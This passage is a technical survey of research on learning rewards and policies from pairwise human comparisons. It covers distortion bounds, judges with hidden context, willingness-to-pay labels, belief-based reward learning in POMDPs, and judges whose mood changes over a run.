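Zhao, Dai and Awasthi extend the example to a general model of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model already trained on a large body of text. They assume that the language model already has m strategies and that post-training only changes when it uses each one. The language model sorts queries into a limited number of internal categories and picks a strategy for each category, possibly at random. There are far more queries than categories, so queries that need different strategies often end up in the same category.

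*Distortion* measures the loss as the best achievable average return divided by the average return of the learned policy. The term comes from voting theory, with queries here corresponding to voters and strategies to candidates. The theorem is that for any such model and any learning algorithm, there are returns for which distortion is of order √m even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with 100 strategies and a single category:

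1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups. Queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, queries in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. Below the favourite, every query ranks the other strategies in the same order.
2. The learner sees these rankings and settles on a policy. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so it must use at least one of the ten favourites with probability 0.1 or less. Suppose this is strategy 7.
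3. Now choose the returns. For queries in group 7, strategy 7 has a return of almost 1 and every other strategy has almost 0. For all other queries, every strategy has a return of about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

The learned policy earns at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per query. Always using strategy 7 would earn about 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With m strategies and √m groups, the same construction gives a ratio that grows as √m. For the construction to work when the model has many categories, each category must contain a similar mix of groups, however the model learns to sort queries. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that such a division exists by showing that a random one works with positive probability.

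The theorem rules out any general guarantee based on error-free comparisons alone. It is a worst-case result, with returns chosen specifically to make the learner fail, and real tasks may be much easier.

A second theorem covers judges who make mistakes, with a distortion that grows roughly in proportion to m. It uses the older form of the Bradley–Terry model, with returns as the strengths, so the judge prefers A to B with probability G(A)/(G(A) + G(B)). Such a judge picks a return of 1 over 0.01 with probability 0.99, and 0.01 over 0.0001 with the same probability. Even exact choice probabilities therefore reveal only the ratio of returns within each query, not which queries matter most. The logistic version of the model depends on differences between returns instead, and gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.502 for the same two pairs. The theorem does not apply to this version, and Zhao, Dai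 and Awasthi acknowledge that comparisons can then be sufficient.

They suspect that this problem helps explain why training on comparisons has done little to improve reasoning. Backtracking, when a model stops to check and revise its work, resembles strategy C because it is unnecessary on most queries but valuable when the first attempt contains an error. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between two correct answers, only one of which involved backtracking. Under standard instructions, it preferred the answer without backtracking on 78 percent of maths questions, and on 72 percent when they compared the shortest answer of each kind. On LiveBench, a mixed benchmark, it preferred the answer without backtracking 52 percent of the time and the one with backtracking 41 percent.

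Both answers in this test were always correct, so it leaves out the cases in which backtracking helps most. The test is evidence that judges dislike unnecessary backtracking, but not that comparisons across all answers, including wrong ones, would favour the worse strategy.

### Hidden context

In the three-query example, the learner knows which query each comparison came from, even though the policy cannot act on that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues study a harder case, in which the judge's choice is affected by information that the reward model does not receive. They call this information *hidden context*. It could be who the judge is, which instructions the judge followed or what day it was.

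Their example is whether a company's assistant for college applicants should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, but for the others it could determine whether they can afford college.

Suppose that mentioning the grant changes the return by −1 for 70 percent of students and by +5 for the other 30 percent. The average change is −0.7 + 1.5 = +0.8, so the assistant should mention it. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry model, those in the first group prefer the answer with the grant with probability 0.27 and those in the second with probability 0.993. The answer's overall win rate is

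0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.993 = 0.486.

The answer that mentions the grant wins only 49 percent of comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores mentioning the grant about 0.05 lower than not mentioning it, and more data only makes this wrong ranking more certain. If the students never made mistakes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, the answer would win only 30 percent.

The logistic curve is almost flat at a difference of 5, so a stronger preference among the minority would barely change the win rate. If the grant were worth 50 to them instead of 5, the average benefit would rise from 0.8 to 14.3, but the win rate would rise only from 48.6 to 48.8 percent.

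The win rate would be the same if every student slightly disliked the information, with a return difference of −0.055. With one comparison per student, no algorithm can distinguish this population from the one in the example, although the two have different best policies. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every link function that is not a straight line, even with only two options.

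Hidden context is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks the options by their average returns when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. The grant example does not meet this requirement because the hidden income matters much more for one answer than for the other.

Another experiment used a real dataset in which some judges had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The experiment tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts. Training only on the harmlessness labels reduced this to 3.7 percent, and combining the two sets gave 25.1 percent.

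They propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the judgments. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the range reduced the failure rate on the combined data to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This caution makes sense for harmful answers but would be a mistake in the grant example. The answer that mentions the grant has the worse low-end score, so a cautious assistant would not mention the grant.

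### The cost of disagreement between judges

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much hidden disagreement can cost. They assume that each person has returns between 0 and 1, compares one pair and follows a Bradley–Terry model with slope β. For any algorithm, the worst-case distortion is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10, so it gets worse as people choose more reliably. When β is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the possible return differences, so averaging choices is almost the same as averaging returns. When β is large, slight and strong preferences both produce nearly certain choices.

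The standard method of fitting a reward model and maximising it has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, twice the lower bound. If the policy must stay close to the original language model, as developers usually require, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a von Neumann winner, matches the lower bound with or without this requirement. This is a good argument for the von Neumann winner even if the goal is a high average return. Nash learning doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences, but no method can do better in the worst case with this data.

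### Asking judges how much better

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only the direction of each preference can always select the best available model, so they argue that developers should collect different data. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then give identical comparisons even though they want different models.

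One solution is to ask judges for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to replace the worse answer with the better one. The learner fits differences in reward to these amounts. Money is a useful scale because a 5-dollar improvement is worth as much as five 1-dollar improvements, which is not true of steps on a typical rating scale. If the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and answer, this method finds the best model.

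Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such labels from five judges, with little extra time per label. The judges never paid any money, and some valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. On a small set of shared examples, agreement between judges was about 67 percent. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each judge's amounts by that judge's standard deviation. This stops a judge who names large sums from dominating, but it would also hide that some people care more than others.

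On held-out amounts, a model trained on the judges' amounts had 56 percent less squared prediction error than one trained on comparisons. This suggests the amounts contain information about strength that the other model had not learned. But the test favours the first model, because it was trained to predict amounts.

In a more convincing experiment, judges in 401 cases labelled the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of cases, while training on comparisons did so in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 percent, with ties counted as correct for both.

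With full training of a language model, the results were more mixed:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

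The model trained on amounts did worse on style and better on substance, which is the trade the method should make. However, Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures, and a win rate of 5.9 percent is still very low. Scores on factual benchmarks were almost the same. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on amounts scored 56.4 percent and the one trained on comparisons scored 56.7. The advantage also depended heavily on how strongly training penalised departures from the original model. The gap in the first row grew to 15 points with a weaker penalty and vanished with a stronger one.

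Asking people for numbers has its own problems, since they may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating, a long-known finding cited in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Another option is to ask whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that this is often easier than giving a number and that many datasets already include such labels. Reward models can also learn from these labels. Those in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) predicted preference strength to within one level about 85 percent of the time, although this is a lenient standard if the scale has few levels.

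Judges may need to add only a few numeric answers to their rankings. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting-theory result in which the number of answers needed to limit distortion to a constant factor grows only as the square of log m, where m is the number of alternatives.

### When choice frequencies are enough

Defenders of comparisons can reply that a Bradley–Terry judge's choice frequencies already show how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how ordinary reward models learn strength implicitly in this way.

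This works in the three-query example. Suppose the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. On query 3, the judge prefers B to C with probability 0.62 if C's return is 0.5, and 0.71 if it is 0.1. The learner can find out which return is correct by repeating the comparison. It can measure the other differences in the same way, add them up across the queries and choose the best strategy. The learner can do this because it can tell the queries apart, even though the policy still cannot.

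The calculation requires a known link function with the same scale in every situation. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that people's choices follow such a function. Judges may prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake almost 100 percent of the time, and prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice just as often. A Bradley–Terry learner would treat the two improvements as equally important. This objection seems serious, because how often people choose correctly probably depends on how easy a difference is to notice as well as on how much it matters.

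Hidden context adds another requirement. In the grant example, the learner needs repeated, independent comparisons from the same student on the same question. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many. If a student prefers the first answer with probability p, the log-odds can be written as an infinite sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

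The term p³ is the probability that the first answer wins three comparisons in a row. Three comparisons per student are therefore enough to estimate the average of p³ over all students, even though they are too few to estimate p accurately for any one student. With d comparisons per student, the learner can estimate the first d terms, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows.

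In the grant example, the first term averages −0.03 across students. The running total stays negative through the fourth term and rises to 0.02 with the fifth. With this method, the learner so needs five comparisons per student, from enough students, to discover that mentioning the grant is better on average.

If the average returns of any two options differ by at least Δ, the number of comparisons needed per person and task grows only as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations can therefore produce identical data if they have the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and this can happen even when their average returns favour different options.

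These repeats add little burden in theory, but existing datasets rarely contain them. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. People may also repeat their earlier answers, and the algorithm has to track which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both the standard method and Nash learning when each user gives several comparisons, because these methods pool the results.

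The alternative is to help the policy tell people apart. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies assistants that have some information about their users, such as saved settings. Its algorithm needs only one comparison per user and learns a policy that depends on which groups the user belongs to. The policy approaches the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, that group's distortion approaches 1, provided the policy is free to give that answer. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the old worst case remains.

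They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

In the grant example, an assistant that knew each student's income could give each group the answer it prefers, so it would need only the direction of the preferences. If it could only estimate the probability that a student has a low income, it would also need their strengths. Mentioning the grant gains 5 if the student has a low income and loses 1 otherwise, so the assistant should mention it whenever that probability is above one in six.

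## Learning a reward through an estimated hidden state

An assistant that can only estimate a student's income has one hidden fact to estimate, and it does not change. Robots and medical systems often have to track a hidden state that changes while they act, using noisy observations and an imperfect model of the world. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse how well a learner in this position can recover a reward from comparisons. Their main finding is that errors in the learner's model can cause errors in the learned reward that more comparisons do not correct.

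### Why the reward needs the history

The tiger problem is a simple POMDP, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) takes from a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and hears a growl from the left. The same update as in the machine example gives a belief of (0.5 × 0.85)/(0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97. If the first growl had come from the right, the second would have brought the belief back to 0.5.

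These two histories end with the same observation, a growl from the left, but the best action differs. Suppose the prize gives a reward of 1, the tiger gives −10, and walking away gives 0. After two growls from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. After one growl from each side, the expected reward is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. A reward model that received only the latest observation would have to give opening that door the same score in both cases.

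After a single growl, the expected reward of opening the door is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so the agent should keep listening. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports that an agent with no belief and another that described its belief in words each opened a door after one reading in all 40 episodes. Each found the prize 32 times but had an average return of −12, because the penalty for the tiger is much larger than the reward for the prize.

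Zolnouri and Cayci's method gives the reward model a numerical belief at every step:

1. The learner estimates a model of the world from recorded runs that show actions and observations but not hidden states. It uses a version of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between working out how likely each hidden state was under the current model and adjusting the model to fit.
2. For each trajectory that the judge compared, it uses the estimated model to compute the belief at every step.
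3. It averages the reward features over each belief and adds up the averages. If the features are "found the prize" and "met the tiger", opening the right-hand door at a belief of 0.97 counts as 0.97 of a prize and 0.03 of a tiger.
4. It fits the weights of these features to the judge's choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

An error in the first step can affect all the later ones. Suppose the learner wrongly estimates that the agent hears correctly only 75 percent of the time. After two growls from the left, it computes a belief of 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, instead of 0.97. A judge with the right model prefers opening the right-hand door to walking away, with log-odds of 0.67. If the learner is given the prize's value of 1, it solves 0.9 − 0.1w = 0.67 for w, the penalty for opening the tiger's door, and gets 2.3 instead of 10.

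With this reward and model, the learner would wrongly open the door after a single growl. Repeating the comparison a million times would measure the 0.67 more precisely, but the estimate of w would still be 2.3.

### How belief errors accumulate

A belief depends on the previous belief, so an error at one step can affect every later one. Zolnouri and Cayci limit this effect with two numbers, called Dobrushin coefficients. (They are unrelated to the κ in the regret bounds for duels.)

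The coefficient κ_P measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and κ_P is the smallest overlap across all pairs of states and all actions. In the earlier machine example, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1, while a broken one stays broken. The smaller probabilities are 0 for "working" and 0.1 for "broken", so κ_P is 0.1.

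The coefficient κ_Φ measures the overlap between observations in the same way. If the machine works, the warning light is on with probability 0.1 and off with probability 0.9. If it is broken, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The smaller probability is 0.1 for on and 0.2 for off, and their sum gives a κ_Φ of 0.3. A κ_P near 1 means that the current hidden state hardly affects the next one, and a κ_Φ near 1 means that observations reveal almost nothing about the hidden state.

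The stability condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Zolnouri and Cayci measure belief error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, the beliefs 0.97 and 0.9 are 0.07 apart. They prove that the average belief error at each step is at most α times the error at the previous step, plus a new error c that comes from inaccuracies in the learner's model and is proportional to their size. If the initial belief is right, the average error never exceeds c/(1 − α).

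With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5. The bound on the error is c after one step, 1.5c after two and 1.75c after three, and it never exceeds 2c. With κ_P = 0.5 and the same κ_Φ, α is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the beliefs may still be accurate in practice. The same calculation would allow an error of more than 340c after 20 steps. Zolnouri and Cayci's four-state example has α = 0.88, so errors could grow to about 8c.

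The main theorem covers log-linear models, in which each probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of known features. An extension covers neural networks only if they are very wide and their weights stay close to their starting values during training. The reward analysis can also use beliefs from any other source, such as a network trained to predict them directly, if their average error is known to be small.

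### Forgetful worlds and uninformative observations

The condition is easier to meet when differences between hidden states fade quickly. It always holds if κ_P is above 0.75, but then less than a quarter of any difference between two hidden states carries over to the next step, and less than a sixteenth to the step after that, so old observations soon become useless. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to keep a belief is that old observations matter.

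Neither example above meets the condition. For the machine, α is 2.8. In the tiger problem, listening does not move the tiger, so κ_P is 0 and α is 3.1.

The condition is also easier to meet when observations reveal little, which is more surprising because more informative observations should make it easier to correct a wrong belief. With its κ_P of 0.1, the machine would meet the condition only if κ_Φ were above 0.96, which would make the warning light almost useless.

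The explanation comes from *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019), which derives a similar condition for a learner with the right model but the wrong initial belief. The paper shows that a new observation can move two beliefs further apart. In its example, the sum of the absolute differences between two beliefs about three states is 0.30 before an observation and 0.37 on average after it. One possible observation rules out the third state and raises the probability of the first state from 0.05 to 0.19 under one belief and from 0.20 to 0.48 under the other.

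McDonald and Yüksel's proof therefore relies on the transitions to bring beliefs together, and treats observations only as something that could push them apart. They point out that this makes the bound loose. If an observation reveals the state exactly, any two beliefs agree afterwards, but the bound still allows the difference between them to double.

Their condition is (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1. If both coefficients are 0.5, the left side is 0.75, so the effect of a wrong initial belief fades. Zolnouri and Cayci's α is 1.25 in the same environment, because their learner has the wrong model and makes a new error at every step.

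Informative observations can also keep beliefs accurate. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) assume that any two beliefs predict observations that differ at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. They prove that the effect of a wrong initial belief then fades exponentially, whatever the transitions are. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, γ and κ_Φ are both 0.5, so Zolnouri and Cayci's result would require κ_P to be above 0.6.

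Golowich and colleagues' result does not cover cases where the model is wrong, but Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had already bounded the errors that accumulate when the model is slightly wrong, in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (2007). Their bound depends on how much the observations reveal, from 0 for an unobservable state to 1 for a fully visible one. This seems a more promising basis for learning about states that change slowly, such as a chronic illness. Zolnouri and Cayci list weaker stability conditions as future work.

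### Three sources of error in the reward

Let N be the number of comparisons, d the number of reward features, T the number of steps in a trajectory and ε the average belief error per step. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the error in the reward weights is at most

√d/(ρ√N) + T·B·ε/√ζ + R·√ζ.

B and R limit the size of the features and the weights, and ρ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, written 1/κ in the regret bounds. In the theorem, errors count more in features that differed a lot between the compared trajectories. The number ζ adds a minimum amount to how much errors in each feature count, even if that feature never differed.

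| Part of the bound | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √d/(ρ√N) | The judge's random mistakes | More comparisons |
| T·B·ε/√ζ | Wrong beliefs, which produce wrong features | A better model of the world |
| R·√ζ | The minimum weight in the error measure | A smaller ζ, which better beliefs allow |

The judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a wrong estimate of how well the agent hears distorts the features the same way every time. The theorem sets ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the two terms that don't contain N shrink like √ε. To halve them, the learner must reduce its belief error to a quarter. Once N is large compared with 1/ε, improving the sensors or the model makes more sense than collecting more comparisons.

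Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately in simulations. To test the beliefs, they used worlds with 20 hidden states and ran the true model and a slightly altered one on the same histories. The average difference between the two models' beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. It was roughly proportional to the size of the alteration, and larger in worlds with a higher α.

They tested EM on five worlds they had chosen to suit the theory. With 80,000 runs of 200 steps each, 20 rounds of EM reduced the median error to about 42 percent of its starting value. This is a modest improvement for so much data, and the theory also requires EM to start close to the right answer.

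In the reward experiment, Zolnouri and Cayci altered the features to produce a chosen belief error between 0.05 and 0.30. They did not use an estimated model or compute beliefs from observations. They then fitted rewards to between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. As the theorem predicts, more comparisons reduced the error in the reward, and larger belief errors generally increased it.

All the measured errors were below the theoretical bound, but this is weak evidence for the theorem because the errors could not have exceeded the bound. With a belief error of 0.05 and all constants included, the two terms of the bound that don't depend on N add up to about 8, while the limits on the weights and features already keep the error below 4.

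A small belief error is also hard to guarantee when runs are short. The reward theorem requires a bound that holds with high probability for every trajectory, and this bound contains a term that shrinks only as runs get longer. With α = 0.5, 1,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the term is about 7 for runs of 10 steps even if the model is perfect, while the belief error itself can never exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take runs of about 1,400 steps. Over runs that long, returns can differ so much that 1/ρ becomes extremely large, unless the reward per step is tiny. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting how large they will be.

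### The judge, the data and the policy

The theorem assumes that the judge's choices follow the *expected* return, given the observations and a correct model of the world. The judge must therefore reason perfectly about the hidden state while knowing no more about it than the learner could work out. A specialist who reads the same patient records as the learner might come close to meeting this assumption. It fails for a mechanic who looks inside the machine, because the mechanic's choices depend on whether the machine was actually broken.

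Suppose the judge in the tiger problem can see behind the doors. The judge prefers opening the right-hand door to walking away 73 percent of the time when the prize is behind it, and almost never when the tiger is. After two growls from the left, opening that door therefore wins 0.97 × 0.73, or about 71 percent, of the comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.89 instead of 0.67. Even a learner with perfect beliefs would conclude that the penalty for meeting the tiger is about 2.6, and it would conclude the same if the true penalty were 100. This is the same problem as averaging over hidden context, and Zolnouri and Cayci's bound does not cover it.

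Their analysis also takes the data as fixed, comparing the learner's beliefs with the correct ones on the same recorded actions and observations. This is appropriate for fitting a reward to an existing dataset, but a policy trained on that reward will choose different actions and may reach situations the data did not cover. The learner that puts the penalty for the tiger at 2.3 would open doors after a single growl. If the recorded agents always waited for two, no comparison in the dataset would reveal the mistake.

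Zolnouri and Cayci do not prove that the learner finds a good policy. Their closest result bounds the error in the estimated value of the policy that collected the data. But converting the weight error into a value error involves dividing by √ζ, which turns the R·√ζ term in the bound into a constant. The bound therefore adds no information, because it is never smaller than the largest error that the limits on the weights already allow. A useful guarantee would have to cover a policy that is computed from the wrong model and acts on the wrong beliefs, which they leave to future work.

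### When a POMDP can be learned

POMDPs are difficult even when the learner knows the reward. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main obstacles. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even with a correct model, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. Even with just two actions and two observations, a policy may have to distinguish about a trillion 20-step histories. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, and Golowich and colleagues note that this policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall.

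A learner that has to discover the model also needs data, and in the worst case the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length. This happens when the observations carry no information until the end of the episode, so the agent has to guess a whole sequence of actions, as with a combination lock.

Liu and colleagues show that the amount of data becomes manageable if the POMDP is *weakly revealing*, meaning that any two beliefs with no possible states in common predict noticeably different observations. It is not enough for every pair of states to look different. Suppose a sensor always reads high in state A, always low in state B, and high half the time in state C. All three states look different, but an agent that is certainly in C has the same chance of a high reading as one that is equally likely to be in A or B.

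The condition can be checked using a matrix of observation probabilities with one column for each state. Its smallest singular value, which measures how close the columns are to being linearly dependent, must be above some positive number. This value is 0.7 for the growls in the tiger problem, and it would be 0 if the agent heard the growl from the correct side only half the time.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE), repeats three steps:

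1. It keeps every model of the world that explains the past observations almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. Among these, it picks the model that promises the highest return, and runs the best policy for that model.
3. It adds the new run to the data. If the model was too optimistic, the new observations will help to rule it out.

The regret over K episodes grows as √K times a polynomial in the problem size and the reciprocal of the singular value. If there are more hidden states than observations, a variant of OMLE can use sequences of m observations instead of single ones. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

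The tiger problem meets Liu and colleagues' condition because the growls are informative enough, but it fails Zolnouri and Cayci's. A sensor that gives purely random readings fails Liu and colleagues' condition but meets Zolnouri and Cayci's, as long as κ_P is above 0. The conditions differ because Liu and colleagues' is meant for discovering the model, while Zolnouri and Cayci's is meant to keep errors in an estimated model from accumulating. But Zolnouri and Cayci's learner also has to estimate its model, so they separately assume that the observations are informative enough to do this. Their full method therefore works only in a middle range, where observations reveal enough to learn the model but not so much that α exceeds 1.

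OMLE needs a reasonable amount of data, but it searches through all the plausible models, which takes an impractical amount of computation. If the model is known, informative observations also make planning easier. Golowich and colleagues' planning algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, achieve this under a weaker condition. They require only that some rule guesses the state correctly from a single observation with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is 0.5, the chance that the last seven guesses were all wrong is below 1 percent. The planner can't identify the correct guesses, but it can track the probability that each one is the most recent correct guess. This summary is compact enough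 to plan with, even if the effect of a wrong initial belief never fades.

In Liu and colleagues' setting, the reward is a known function of what the agent observes. With comparisons, the learner would have to learn the reward too. If the judge's choices follow the expected return given the observations, the visible history determines that return, so Wang and colleagues' preference-to-reward interface could in principle estimate it for OMLE. Belief features could keep the number of comparisons low, but computing them would require the model that the learner is still trying to learn. The approach would also fail if the judge could see behind the doors, because the judge's choices would then depend on a return that the visible history doesn't determine.

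## A judge whose inner state changes: partially observed reward-states

A reader who loses patience halfway through a chatbot's answer may mark down a sentence that would have pleased them a minute earlier. The learner sees the whole text, so unlike in the tiger problem, it does not have to estimate anything about the world, but it cannot see the reader's mood. Kausik and colleagues analyse learning from such a judge, first with numeric feedback and then with duels. Unlike Zolnouri and Cayci, they prove results about the learner's final policy as well as the reward it learns.

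### Visible states and hidden moods

Their model, called a PORMDP, adds a hidden reward-state to an MDP. At each of the H steps in a run:

1. The learner sees the current state and chooses an action. The next visible state depends only on these two, as in any MDP.
2. The judge enters a reward-state, such as amused, bored or 60 percent confident that the text is going somewhere. Its probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the judge's earlier reward-states.
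3. The visible state, the reward-state and the action together determine the reward.
4. At p of the H steps, the judge gives feedback, such as a thumbs-up whose probability rises with the reward.

Only the rewards at those p steps count towards the return. p is 1 if the judge rates a finished answer and H if the judge marks every line of a proof. In a duel, the judge compares the two runs at each of the p steps, and each judgment depends on the difference between their rewards at that step.

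Suppose the visible state is the user's latest message, and a joke gets a reward of 2 from an amused user but −1 from an irritated one. The same joke in reply to the same message can then get either reward, depending on how the conversation has gone.

Kausik and colleagues prove that the learner doesn't need to know exactly how the reward-states change, which it cannot learn because it never observes them. Any visible history implies some distribution over the judge's current reward-state, and averaging the reward over that distribution gives the right value for every policy that acts on the visible history. If a certain history leaves the user irritated 30 percent of the time, the joke is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 after that history. The learner can therefore ignore the reward-states and learn a function from visible histories to rewards.

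Many earlier models are special cases of PORMDPs. An ordinary MDP is a PORMDP with only one reward-state. In Dueling RL, the reward-state is the weighted sum of a run's features. PORMDPs also include *reward machines*, in which a small automaton tracks progress on a task and the reward depends on the automaton's state.

### Why it is not an ordinary POMDP

The hidden state of a POMDP has to contain everything that helps to predict the next state. The visible state and the reward-state together may not be enough, because a judge's mood may depend on a remark from ten steps ago. Adding the whole history to the state would fix this, but it would make the number of states enormous. With 10 visible states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 20^10 histories, or about 10 trillion.

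Even if each reward-state depends only on the previous one, the resulting POMDP can have far more hidden states than observations, and few guarantees are known for this case. OMLE, the optimistic algorithm from the last section, can handle some of these POMDPs, but it assumes the reward is a known function of the agent's observations. Here the reward is unknown and depends on the hidden state.

A PORMDP is also simpler than a POMDP in that its visible states follow Markov transitions, so the learner needs memory only to predict the judge. Kausik and colleagues' algorithms take advantage of this.

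### A task that needs memory

The proof that memory matters uses two visible states and two actions, which can be pictured as a lamp that is on or off and a button that the agent can press or leave alone. The lamp is off at first. At every later step it is on with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. The judge wants the agent to press the button until the lamp first comes on, and never after that. A run that follows this rule has return 1, and any other run has return 0.

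A policy that remembers whether the lamp has been on always gets 1. A memoryless policy can get the first two steps right, but it has a problem at the third if the lamp is off. With probability 1/4 the lamp has been off all along and the agent should press. With probability 1/4 the lamp was on at the second step and the agent should not. The policy sees the same thing in both cases, so any choice fails in one of them, and choosing at random fails just as often on average. Its value is therefore at most 3/4, even if it knows which step it is on, and its regret over T runs is at least T/4. (The printed proof assumes the same chance of pressing at the second step whether the lamp is on or off. Counting the cases at the third step covers every memoryless policy and gives the same bound.)

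Kausik and colleagues conclude that ignoring reward-states can be bad for alignment. In this task, a designer could easily solve the problem by adding "the lamp has been on" to the state. The problem is harder when nobody knows which past events the judge cares about.

### Learning the judge and the world separately

An obvious approach is to treat each history as a separate state and run an ordinary algorithm. This is very wasteful, because the learner would have to learn the transition probabilities again for each of the 10 trillion histories. Kausik and colleagues' main algorithm, POR-UCRL, uses histories only to learn the reward:

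1. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each visible state and action, and keeps every transition model close enough to the estimate.
2. For each feedback step, it finds the function from histories to rewards that best fits the judge's feedback, and keeps every function that fits nearly as well.
3. It considers all the remaining models of the world and the judge, together with all history-dependent policies, and picks the combination that promises the highest return.
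4. It runs that policy and adds the new run and feedback to the data.

As with OMLE, runs that fall short of the promised return help to rule out models that were too optimistic.

With S visible states and A actions, the regret over T runs is at most of order

(pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E · d_C)) · √T,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum runs over the p steps with feedback.

The term pS√(HA) comes from learning the visible environment. It depends on the number of states and actions instead of the number of histories, so for 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and one piece of feedback at the end, it is only about 45.

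The sum comes from learning the judge. Here d_C is the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different reward functions the learner considers possible. The *eluder dimension*, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest list of histories in which feedback on the earlier ones never determines the reward of the next. If the reward is linear in d known features of the run, d_C and d_E are both about d, so with three features the sum is about 3.

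The same analysis gives a sample complexity for this example of about 200,000 runs to learn the environment and 900 to learn the judge, ignoring constants, to find a policy within 0.1 of the best. A judge with moods is therefore not necessarily harder to learn than the environment if a few known features capture the moods.

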